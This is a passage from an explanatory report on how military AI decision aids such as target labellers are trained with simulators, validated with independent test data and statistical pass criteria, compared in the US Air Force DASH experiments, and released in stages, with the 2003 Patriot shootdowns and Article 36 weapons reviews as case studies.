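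Live simulation includes real haze and camera faults, but repeating it is expensive and the weather may change between trainees. Virtual simulation lets every trainee face the same decoy in the same fog. The Department of Defense testing manual calls for a mix of live, virtual and constructive technology to supplement live tests of AI systems and repeat particular scenarios.

Constructive simulation can run thousands of battles overnight, but it depends on assumptions about how people behave. Maathuis and Cools simulated an operator and an AI system planning a strike together. They set the operator's expertise at 0.50, the AI's competence at 0.40 and the operator's initial trust at 0.40, and used equations to describe how these changed. In the simulation, trust collapsed when the situation was very uncertain. This result is worth testing on real operators, but it comes from the numbers and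 equations they chose, so it isn't evidence that operators behave this way.

*AI‑Driven Simulation For Officer Training* (Katsarov, 2026) criticises many current simulators for their scripted scenarios and predictable outcomes, which can teach officers to follow procedures instead of using judgement. It proposes software that generates new scenarios and adapts them to each trainee. Trainees would find it harder to memorise the planted errors, but their scores would also be harder to compare, since one trainee might get easier decoys than another. A sensible compromise would be to use adaptive scenarios for practice and a fixed, secret set for certification.

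### Validating the simulator

Trainees can learn the wrong lesson from a simulator. If all the simulated decoys have the same unnaturally smooth edges, trainees will learn to spot smooth edges and then miss real decoys. An army therefore needs to verify and validate a simulator before using it, just as it would a decision aid. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulator for a particular purpose. A simulator good enough for teaching people where the buttons are may be useless for measuring over-reliance on the aid.

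The vehicle simulator has to be realistic for the aid as well as for the trainee. Video that looks convincing to a person may lack the image noise that a neural network responds to, so the aid may give different scores than it would in the field. Trainers can avoid this by replaying real footage with the answers the aid gave. If they write the answers themselves, the errors have to follow the same pattern as the aid's real errors, because random errors won't show trainees how haze or woods affect the aid.

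One way to validate the simulator is to run the same operators through matching cases on a live range. If those who accept the most wrong labels in the simulator also accept the most on the range, the simulator is useful for ranking operators. If the rates are also similar, commanders can use it to estimate how many wrong labels operators will accept. A major change to the aid, the camera or the display would require repeating part of this comparison.

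### What may not transfer to combat

Even a live range can't reproduce the fear of being killed or the knowledge that a wrong answer will kill somebody. These could make an operator more careful than in training, or more willing to accept any answer that removes a threat. The laboratory experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Trainees also know that the simulation probably contains planted errors, so they look for them. An operator who has used an aid for six months without noticing a mistake has much less reason to look. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months or years in real work, while their experiment had to produce them within hours. Over-reliance is therefore likely to be lower on the day of an examination than later.

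Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that security staff inspect, then telling them at once that the image was a test. An army could insert fictitious tanks into the images operators see during surveillance shifts, which would give them regular feedback and measure their over-reliance when they aren't expecting a test. This would be much more dangerous in a targeting system. The software would have to remove every fictitious tank before anyone could copy it into a target record, and a single failure could lead to a strike on a place where there was never a tank.

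## How a decision aid is validated before use

Armed forces test a decision aid in two main ways. Developmental tests, run while engineers are still building the aid, help to find faults and check the aid against its specification. In operational tests, typical users operate the whole system under realistic conditions, so these tests provide most of the evidence for validation.

In the United States, the Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental tests of AI systems, and DoD Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, covers operational tests. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes up to July 2026 and shows no amendment or replacement of the manual. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no newer edition of the guidebook up to April 2026.

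The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its procedure in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It separates what projects "must" do from what they "should" do, and its cover note calls the document as a whole an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a process of ten levels, from a first idea (level 0) to monitoring in service (level 9), with a review at the end of each. This process appears in an annex of example frameworks, so it has less force than the British and American documents.

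None of these procedures relies on trying every possible input. The guidebook explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes to the input, and because developers change the software quickly. Testers therefore have to generalise from a sample, but the guidebook warns that the same properties make this harder.

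### Stating the intended use and its limits

Validation starts with a written statement of what the aid is for. For the vehicle labeller, it might read: "This aid helps trained analysts find battle tanks in daylight video from this type of drone, at 1,000 to 3,000 metres, over desert and farmland, with visibility above 5 kilometres. It does not show whose tank it is." The statement should also give the expected base rate, since the share of alarms that are correct depends on it.

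JSP 936 calls such a set of conditions the operational design domain. Testers must cover all of it, including its edges, and must also show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. They would need to try the labeller at just over 5 kilometres' visibility, where it should still work, and in thick fog, where it should warn the analyst or give no answer.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence projects, recommends organising the evidence around explicit claims. "Over farmland, about 95% of labels scored 0.95 are right" is a better claim than "The labeller is reliable", which no result could clearly refute. A tester can check the more specific claim against results, and a commander can see when it no longer applies.

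Under the European process, developers are also asked to justify the scenarios they tested and to analyse the risk from those they left out. A commander probably needs the list of untested scenarios more than the list of tested ones. If the untested scenarios include snow, for example, someone can decide before winter whether to keep using the labeller then.

Testers should also measure how well analysts do before the aid arrives. JSP 936 allows a project to argue that an AI's risk is no greater than that of the people or technology it replaces. Nobody can make or refute that argument without a record of how many tanks analysts missed before they had the aid.

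### The manual's four kinds of dataset

The American manual separates the data for building a model from the data for judging it:

| Dataset | Use | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tuning the settings of the training process | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the trained model | Yes; they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | No |

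Developers use the validation dataset to choose between versions of a model before anyone has shown that the model is useful, so the dataset, despite its name, has little to do with validating the aid.

The independent test set matters most, because developers who can see test results will choose whichever version does best on them. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the labeller, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 200 images. By luck alone, the best version will score about 94%. On images the developer has never seen, it will score about 90%.

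The manual requires the independent set to share no examples with the other three. The independent set should represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as defence plans, and include familiar conditions, unfamiliar conditions and some faulty inputs. It should also grow over time. A "trusted agent" helps the test organisations maintain the test data. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment.

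As a similar safeguard, JSP 936 has a separate team verify the model on its own data, which the team should collect separately if possible. JSP 936 also advises projects to check whether synthetic images are realistic as input to the model, since, as with simulator video, looking realistic to a person is not enough. The American manual permits synthetic images in both training and independent test data.

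The European process recommends checking every new version against a "golden data set" during integration. This is a good way to find out whether an update has broken something. But if developers see the results each time, they will gradually tune the model to that data set, so a release decision still needs data they haven't seen.

### Pass criteria for confidence scores

The manual requires test strategies to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", but it names no measure of calibration and sets no pass mark. JSP 936 says that models should give measures of uncertainty that their users can understand, which is weaker than requiring evidence that the measures are correct. Each programme therefore has to write its own criterion.

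A sensible criterion applies to each operating condition separately, at the scores on which people will act. The number of cases needed to estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Suppose labels with scores near 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. To measure that rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, testers need 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0004, or about 456 cases with scores near 0.95. If only one alert in ten scores that high, they need about 4,560 alerts for each condition.

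Suppose the programme decides that the labeller passes in a condition if the whole plausible range for the share of right labels lies between 92% and 98%. The results for alerts scored near 0.95 might be:

| Condition | Alerts | Right | Plausible range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 456 | 435 | 93–97% | Pass |
| Edge of a wood | 456 | 400 | 84–90% | Fail |
| Light haze | 60 | 57 | 86–98% | Not shown |

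In haze, 95% of the labels were right, which matches the score, but 60 alerts are too few to rule out a true figure of 87%. Testers will still be tempted to record a pass. Rejecting a score often takes much less evidence than confirming it. In the earlier test of 400 alerts, 80 of the 100 alerts scored at 0.95 were right. That gives a plausible range of 71–87%, which excludes 95% and is enough to reject the score.

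The mix of objects in the test data also matters. JSP 936 notes that developers may have to over-represent rare classes so that the model learns to recognise them, and that subsets split from one dataset should have the same characteristics as the original. A project that follows both recommendations could check calibration on footage in which half the vehicles are tanks, even if tanks are rare in the field. The testers would then have to correct the scores for the real base rate or collect a separate sample with that rate.

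### Ruling out rare errors

Some errors are serious enough that a programme wants them to be very rare, such as labelling an ambulance as a tank. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that an aid with exactly that rate would get through without an error no more than 5% of the time:

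0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,995

If the aid has to work in desert, farmland and towns, by day and by night, and in clear air and haze, there are 12 combinations of conditions. If it must pass a separate test in each one, validation takes 12 times as many trials as a single test would.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials without an error | For 12 conditions |
|---|---|---|
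| 1 in 20 | 59 | 708 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,588 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 35,940 |

A good aid can easily fail such a test. An aid with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has only about a 3% chance of completing 35,940 trials without an error. Allowing one error in each condition raises its chance of passing to about 36%, but requires about 4,740 trials per condition.

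The trials also have to be independent, and video frames rarely are. Suppose testers collect 100 frames from each of 30 flights, and errors within a flight are modestly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1). The 3,000 frames then give an accuracy estimate only about as precise as 275 independent frames would. Adding flights would improve the estimate much more than adding frames from the same flights.

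Given these numbers, anyone reading a claim of 99.9% reliability in all conditions should ask how many trials support it. The numbers are also a reason to define the intended use narrowly. A programme that restricts the labeller to daylight halves the number of conditions and can run the trials it saves in the remaining conditions.

### Testing the aid inside the full system

A model that passes its tests on a developer's computer may behave differently on a drone or inside a larger platform. The American manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with the other components, and to consider the effects of compressing or converting it for other hardware. If a system contains several models, testers must consider each one and the combined result. JSP 936 also requires projects to analyse any differences between the test environment and the final operational system.

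The European process recommends metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs change as they should when the input changes. If testers shift an image by ten pixels, the label should stay the same. If they feed one report into a fusion platform through two channels, the platform's count of independent sources should not rise. These tests take little effort because testers don't need to know the correct answer, but they can miss consistent errors, such as an image labeller always labelling a lorry as a tank.

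Testers can also deliberately put faults into the data. They might move a recorded position by 300 metres, or give the platform a ten-year-old entry for a barracks alongside a current business listing for a school at the same address. If the platform shows the barracks without a warning, they have found a Minab-type failure before anyone has targeted the building. The manual also requires tests of survivability and lethality to include poisoned training data and attempts to evade the model.

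Traceability needs a practical test as well, since a long list of log fields doesn't show that anyone can use them. A tester who had no part in building the system could pick recommendations at random from the full-system test and start with nothing except the target record's number. For each one, the tester would have to:

- find the original image and confirm from its file fingerprint that nobody has changed it;
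- run the recorded model version on it and get the same score;
- recover what the operator saw, what the operator did and who set the threshold.

If the tester can reconstruct all 59 sampled recommendations, the programme can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 would be impossible to reconstruct. A time limit, perhaps one working day for each, would expose records that exist but that only the vendor can find. The sample should include many recommendations that drew on several sources, because those are the hardest to reconstruct.

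The tester should also check that, given an image whose position turns out to be wrong, the system can list every recommendation that used it. A unit that learns at noon that a camera is faulty needs that list before the afternoon's strikes.

### Testing the human-machine team

Under the American manual, testers' tasks include evaluating whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it performs outside its expected range, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The manual also covers response time, ease of use and the quality of the instructions.

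Two of the manual's measures need additions. The first defines workload as how much work the system can handle, but the operator's workload matters at least as much. The manual calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators elsewhere. The second measure is "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but confidence is harmful if the aid is wrong. A test team would do better to measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly, using planted errors and known answers.

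The basic test compares operators using the aid with similar operators working without it. Suppose analysts alone get 80% of cases right and the programme hopes the aid will raise this to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, testers need about 900 independent cases in each group. At one minute a case, that takes 30 hours of operators' time, which is practical. But answers from one operator resemble each other, as frames from one flight do, so 20 operators with 90 cases each would give testers more information than two operators with 900 each.

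The test cases should include situations that are hard for people as well as for the model, such as a crew facing a queue of alerts near the end of a night shift. A programme could require analysts using the aid to outperform those working without it. It could also require them to accept no more than, say, 20% of the aid's errors, because the team's overall accuracy can hide over-reliance on the aid.

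Early contact with users makes a late failure less likely. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its test policies to require tester involvement in acquisition strategies, repeated testing and continuing user input.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known recent comparisons of people and planning software are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three of which took place in 2025 as experiments rather than operational tests.

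The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes. In DASH-2, that summer, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan.

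Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as a plan that did not use the right kind of sensor for the weather. An officer has to know about sensors to notice such an error. If checking each plan takes a minute, ten plans are ready after about ten minutes, and the speed advantage shrinks from 400 times to about five.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", and says that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if people's plans also had many faults. But that improvement still needs to be tested on new problems, because a developer can nearly always find an adjustment that fixes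 the failures already seen. The article also reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Checking one vendor's solutions at a minute each would take more than 100 hours.

The task in DASH-3, in September, was to produce complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best tool reached 97% and that the organisers saw no hallucinations.

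Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training. The participants worked with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and had to remember about 20 pages of new material.

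The 48% therefore does not measure how well planners do their normal work. It is still useful, because wars produce unfamiliar problems and both the people and the software received the same briefing. It suggests that software may help most when a problem is beyond the staff's experience, which is also when they are least able to catch the software's mistakes.

The company behind the 97% result had converted the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use, and the result depended partly on that preparation. Someone in a headquarters would have to repeat the conversion whenever the data changed, and the published timings don't show how long it took.

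Picking the tool with the best score also tends to overstate how well it performs. Suppose six tools were equally good, each producing valid plans 90% of the time, and judges assessed 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would reach 29 out of 30, or 97%, is about 70%. The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind its figure or the other tools' scores, so luck may have contributed a lot or very little. Testing the winning tool again on new problems would give a fair estimate.

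The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. An error like the wrong sensor in DASH-2 would therefore have had less chance to appear. The absence of hallucinations is hard to interpret without the number of plans. If there were 100 plans, finding no hallucinations would rule out only rates above about 3%.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He expects them to become small parts of a larger command system, in which generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and failures were independent, about 67% of plans would get through all 13 without an error. Certifying new software for classified networks could take months, so the tools had not yet run on the real data. Claude said that two weeks was too short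 to build "all the checks and balances" into the DASH-2 tools.

The published DASH-3 figures also compare software with people, rather than people with and without the software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. An operational test would have to determine whether officers who start from such a plan finish with a better one than they would have written alone.

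### Deciding on release

Test results usually support using an aid in some conditions but not others. Given the invented results above, the labeller could be used over open desert, with software switching off its labels at the edges of woods. In haze, it could run in what the European process calls shadow mode, processing live video without showing its output to decision-makers. Testers would later compare its labels with what analysts found. This tests the labeller on the real mix of vehicles and weather without putting anyone at risk from its mistakes, but it can't show how operators would respond to them.

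A release decision should name the model version, the conditions, the threshold, the operators' required training and a date for review. JSP 936 accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. It also says that projects must not adopt AI if the uncertainty about the evidence is too great.

The person who decides whether to approve a decision aid should be suspicious of a test report that contains no failures, because the test may have been too easy. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, advises that if testers find no negative evidence, "we probably haven't looked hard enough". It also stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. A list of known failures helps trainers choose which errors to plant in exercises.

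### Monitoring the aid and repeating tests

Conditions change after release, so all three procedures continue while the system is in service. The American manual requires a monitoring plan, criteria for when to test again, and timely detection of changes in the data. Testers must also support ways of alerting users and disengaging the system. JSP 936 requires units to monitor the environment and the AI's performance, and recommends that an expert check the AI's output when it supports important or risky decisions.

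The unit could monitor the labeller by checking 100 alerts each week, chosen at random from those scored near 0.95. If the score is right, about five of the labels will be wrong. The unit could investigate whenever ten or more are wrong, which would happen by chance about once in 35 weeks. This check would almost certainly detect a fall to 80% correct labels in the first week, but the chance of detecting a fall to 90% in any one week would be just over half.

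The check works only if analysts can find out the right answers. According to the European process, these often arrive late, so the model's outputs should be recorded for later evaluation. Analysts also need to search a sample of footage in which the labeller marked nothing, because checking only its alerts can't reveal the tanks it missed.

The European document also warns of hidden feedback loops, in which a system influences the data that developers later use to train it. If analysts correct only the boxes the labeller draws, their corrections will contain no examples of the tanks it missed. A model retrained on those corrections could keep missing such tanks, or miss more of them, even as its alerts become more accurate.

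Updates can undo a validation even when they improve the average result. JSP 936 requires testers to check old behaviour as well as new after an update, in case the model has lost an ability it used to have. Under the European process, any change to the deployed version goes back to level 7, the integration stage, or earlier. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
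|---|---|
| Different threshold | Human-machine team; false alarms and misses |
| New database feed | Planted data faults; sample of reconstructed recommendations |
| New camera | Calibration in every condition |
| Retrained model | Independent test set, calibration and a shorter team test |
| Redesigned display | Human-machine team |

The army has to secure the right to do this when it signs the contract. JSP 936 says those drafting contracts should consider access to data and algorithms, as well as the finished models, for as long as the system is in service. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that British contracts still need redesigning to suit the way AI works, even though recent reforms have made procurement faster.

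### Testing generative models that keep changing

As noted earlier, the American manual excludes generative AI. The guidebook leaves it to future editions. Yet these models are already in use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. In August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a general-purpose portal that already offered Gemini, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported. The exclusion doesn't forbid any of this. It means that programmes can't rely on this manual for a method. (The manual does mention hallucinations among the things that could push a system outside its expected limits.)

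It is feasible to test a language model for one task, though not for every possible use. Reviewers can check summaries against their sources claim by claim, as described earlier. For plans, software can check hard limits such as fuel, range, timing and whether a sensor works in cloud. This might have caught the problem in the example Claude gave from DASH-2. Officers can then judge what remains without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote each plan. If two officers often disagree about the same plan, a figure such as "97% valid" depends heavily on who did the judging.

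Once a programme has a graded set of cases, testing a replacement model is much quicker. Suppose the old and new models give equivalent answers in 940 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers have already marked the old answers, so they need to mark only the 60 new answers that differ. If the new model is worse in 40 of these and better in 20, the difference is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. Answers can vary between runs, so testers should run each case several times and count a case as failed if the answer is wrong in any run a user might plausibly see.

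Frequent updates are less of an obstacle to validation than they first appear. Software can run thousands of cases overnight, and the 30 hours of operators' time needed for the team comparison would fit within the 30 days that the Pentagon's strategy allows for getting new models to users. Building the graded cases takes longest, but a programme has to do this only once and can then add to the set.

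Withheld test cases are hard to keep secret if the model runs on a vendor's servers, because every test sends them to the company whose product is being tested. The army can run the model on its own computers, or require the vendor by contract not to keep the cases or train on them.

Testers also need to know which model they are testing. If a platform can send a request to any of several models, each model needs its own test results, as do the instructions and search software used with it. If the vendor can replace the model without notice, the test report may no longer describe the software in use. To avoid this, a programme can fix the version in its contract and keep the old model running until the new one passes.

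## The case for validating before use and the case against waiting

Testing takes time, and a unit at war may want an aid before anyone has finished testing it. The argument for making the unit wait has four premises:

1. An output doesn't show how reliable it is.
2. Operators who are short of time can't catch most of an aid's errors.
3. Some errors do harm that nobody can undo.
4. Tests can find many of these errors in advance.

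If all four premises are true, decision aids should be tested before use, and those whose errors could do more harm should be tested more. A tool that orders spare parts might need a day of checks, while one that nominates targets might need months. The Patriot missile system's shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 help in examining each premise because several official inquiries investigated what went wrong.

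### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

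Patriot followed programmed rules instead of using machine learning, and it was more automatic than a decision aid. But the crew that shot down the Tornado saw a classification on a screen and decided to fire, much as the user of a decision aid would.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot battery's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado matched these rules as it began its descent to an airfield in Kuwait. It also failed to answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew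 had a poor view of other air traffic.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, instead puts the time at less than ten seconds.

The crew did what the Army had trained them to do. The British inquiry reports that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened. The American investigation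 found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley writes that an earlier series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training didn't include information about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

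Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. The share was high because real targets were rare, as hostile vehicles were on the supply road.

Random sampling would have been an impractical way to rule out such a low error rate, because testers would have needed about 61,000 simulated sorties without a mistake. But they could have tested for the weakness directly by simulating friendly aircraft with dead transponders descending towards a battery. A few dozen such flights might have been enough to expose it.

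### How well the premises hold

The Patriot crew's screen wrongly showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and it would have shown the same symbol for a real one. This supports the premise that users can't tell from an output alone how reliable it is. A confidence score would have helped only if somebody had already compared such scores with outcomes, which is a form of validation. The premise is weaker for outputs that users can check themselves. A staff officer can quickly work out whether a proposed flight needs more fuel than the aircraft can carry, so an aid that makes only mistakes of this kind needs less testing.

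The case for validating before use needs only the premise that nobody should count on operators to catch errors until a test has shown that they do. The Army made the mistake of counting on Patriot's operators without such a test. The stronger premise, that operators can't catch most errors, goes too far. Most of the students in the Berlin experiments rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end, and people planning a strike on a fixed building may have days to check it.

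A strike on the wrong target is irreversible. But Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a decision aid's false identification does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. They also warn that aids speed up targeting, so more attacks can take place before anyone discovers that civilians are present. However, failing to stop an incoming missile is irreversible too, so irreversibility is also a reason not to withhold an aid that works.

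Patriot is good evidence that tests can find dangerous errors, but it also shows that finding them isn't enough. After the war, Hawley's team took part in an operational test of upgraded Patriot software, in which friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly ignored the human performance problems found in the test. The case for validating before use therefore also assumes that somebody will have the authority to delay or restrict the aid if the results are bad, and will use it.

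### The case against waiting

Senior American officials think the greater danger is moving too slowly. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has emphasised that the military has historically underused AI. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy states that "speed wins". In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink tells leaders to "dismantle barriers" and get AI into the hands of operators.

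The best argument against waiting is that people can die during the delay. Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. If the Army had kept Patriot at home until it had fixed every known fault, more people might have died than the three aircrew Patriot killed by mistake.

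Whether a test is worth the delay depends on a few quantities. Let q be the chance that an aid has a serious flaw, f the chance that a test would find it, and t the length of the test in months. Let B be the harm that a sound aid prevents each month, H the harm that a flawed one does each month, and d the number of months before users would notice the flaw themselves. Testing first is better if

q × f × H × d > (1 − q) × B × t

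A test is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes by delaying a sound aid. Suppose that an aid has a 20% chance of being flawed, that the test has a 70% chance of catching the flaw, and that users would otherwise take six months to notice it. A one-month test is then worthwhile if a flawed aid does about as much harm each month as a sound one prevents. A one-year test is worthwhile only if the flawed aid does more than 11 times as much harm as the sound one prevents. If users would notice the flaw within a week, even the one-month test is worthwhile only if the flawed aid does at least about 25 times as much.

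The case against waiting is strong when a test is slow or looks for flaws that users would soon notice anyway. It is much weaker against a test that takes a few weeks and looks for hidden flaws, such as overconfident scores. Users often can't tell that scores are overconfident, because a unit may never learn whether the people it struck were fighters.

Another objection is that no test reproduces a war. Patriot's automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system faced nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights. A good test result can therefore give false assurance. A bad result is more informative, since an aid that misses tanks in mild simulated haze is unlikely to do better in thick smoke. The coalition could also have foreseen the mismatch in Iraq, because it was planning the air campaign and had some idea of how many friendly aircraft would be flying.

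Models are also updated often. If the newest one must reach users within 30 days, as the strategy requires, the model tested in a year-long trial will be out of use by the time the report appears. This is a good objection to long, one-off trials, but not to rerunning a set of graded cases on each new model.

Supporters of faster fielding can also point out that unaided people misidentify targets too, often without anyone counting their mistakes. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes proponents' claim that AI will make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law of armed conflict. Demanding near-perfection from software while accepting unmeasured human error would be unreasonable. But nobody can know that an aid outperforms people without measuring both, so this argument supports comparative testing rather than skipping tests.

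A comparison between planning with and without an aid should count total harm as well as the error rate. If a unit without the aid carries out 100 strikes a week and 2% hit the wrong target, it hits two wrong targets a week. If the aid halves the error rate but the unit now carries out 1,000 strikes a week, it hits ten.

Finally, real use provides data that no test range can, with a real enemy, real weather and tired operators. The January strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback "within days not years". This would work well for a tool that drafts supply requests, since users will complain if the wrong parts arrive, but less well for targeting, where the right answer may not be known for months, if ever. The strategy also bases future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Usage is a poor guide to quality, because operators who accept everything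 an aid suggests will use it heavily. Patriot's use in war exposed its classification problem, and three people died, but earlier tests had already found the problem.

### Staged release and shadow running

Commanders don't have to choose between full use and none. They can release an aid in stages, beginning with uses in which mistakes do little harm. For the vehicle labeller, the stages might be:

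| Stage | Permitted use | What the unit learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None; only evaluators see the labels | Whether scores are calibrated on real footage |
| Search | Analysts use labels to decide where to look | How often analysts accept wrong labels |
| Limited targeting | A label can support a target nomination if a separate sensor agrees | Whether the two sources make the same mistakes |
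| Wider targeting | Use in all conditions that have passed | Whether performance changes over time |

Shadow running can supply much of the field data that supporters of early use want, but collecting enough of it takes time. Suppose the labeller produces 20 alerts a day with scores near 0.95. Collecting the 456 cases needed to check those scores in one condition would take 23 days, or more than two months if analysts can establish the truth in only a third of cases. That third would probably be the easier cases, so the results could make the aid look better than it is.

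Shadow running also raises a moral problem. An evaluator might see the labeller mark a tank close to a friendly patrol that is unaware of it. A sensible rule would let evaluators report apparent threats to their own side as unconfirmed tips and have them record each report. This would compromise the trial slightly, but few commanders would accept a rule that required evaluators to stay silent.

Restricting what an aid may do can reduce harm without delaying its release. A tool that compares target lists with current maps could be allowed to hold up a strike but not to propose one. A false alarm would delay the strike, which can be dangerous if the target is about to attack. If the tool missed a school, the outcome would be no worse than without the tool, provided that staff didn't take the lack of a warning as clearance, as some reportedly did before the Minab strike.

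Restrictions might have prevented Patriot from shooting down the Tornado. The British inquiry wanted narrower rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on what Iraq was known to have. Such rules wouldn't have helped the F/A-18, because Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile, which the system was deployed to stop. For such cases, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, as well as protective measures such as safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

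In an emergency, a commander may still have good reason to skip a validation stage. The commander should then record which tests are missing, which uses are allowed and when the permission ends. Without an end date, a temporary exception can easily become normal practice.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

International law already requires one kind of check before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, applies to member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

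A decision aid isn't normally a weapon, but it may be a "means of warfare", a term the treaty doesn't define. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adopts a common definition that includes equipment with "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Under this definition, an aid that helps identify targets needs a review even if people make the final decisions. Buchan's examples include Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to identify people and buildings as possible targets in Gaza. Aids for navigation or terrain mapping wouldn't qualify. An ICRC (2022) article describes a similarly broad reading that covers mine-clearance vehicles.

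This reading makes sense, since a wrong target list can do more damage than a faulty shell. But it isn't settled law, and many states do little to apply the article. Buchan notes that more than 170 states have joined the treaty, while fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. The United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not other means of warfare. That policy would probably cover a targeting sensor built into a missile, but it could easily exclude a platform like Maven, which displays possible targets to people.

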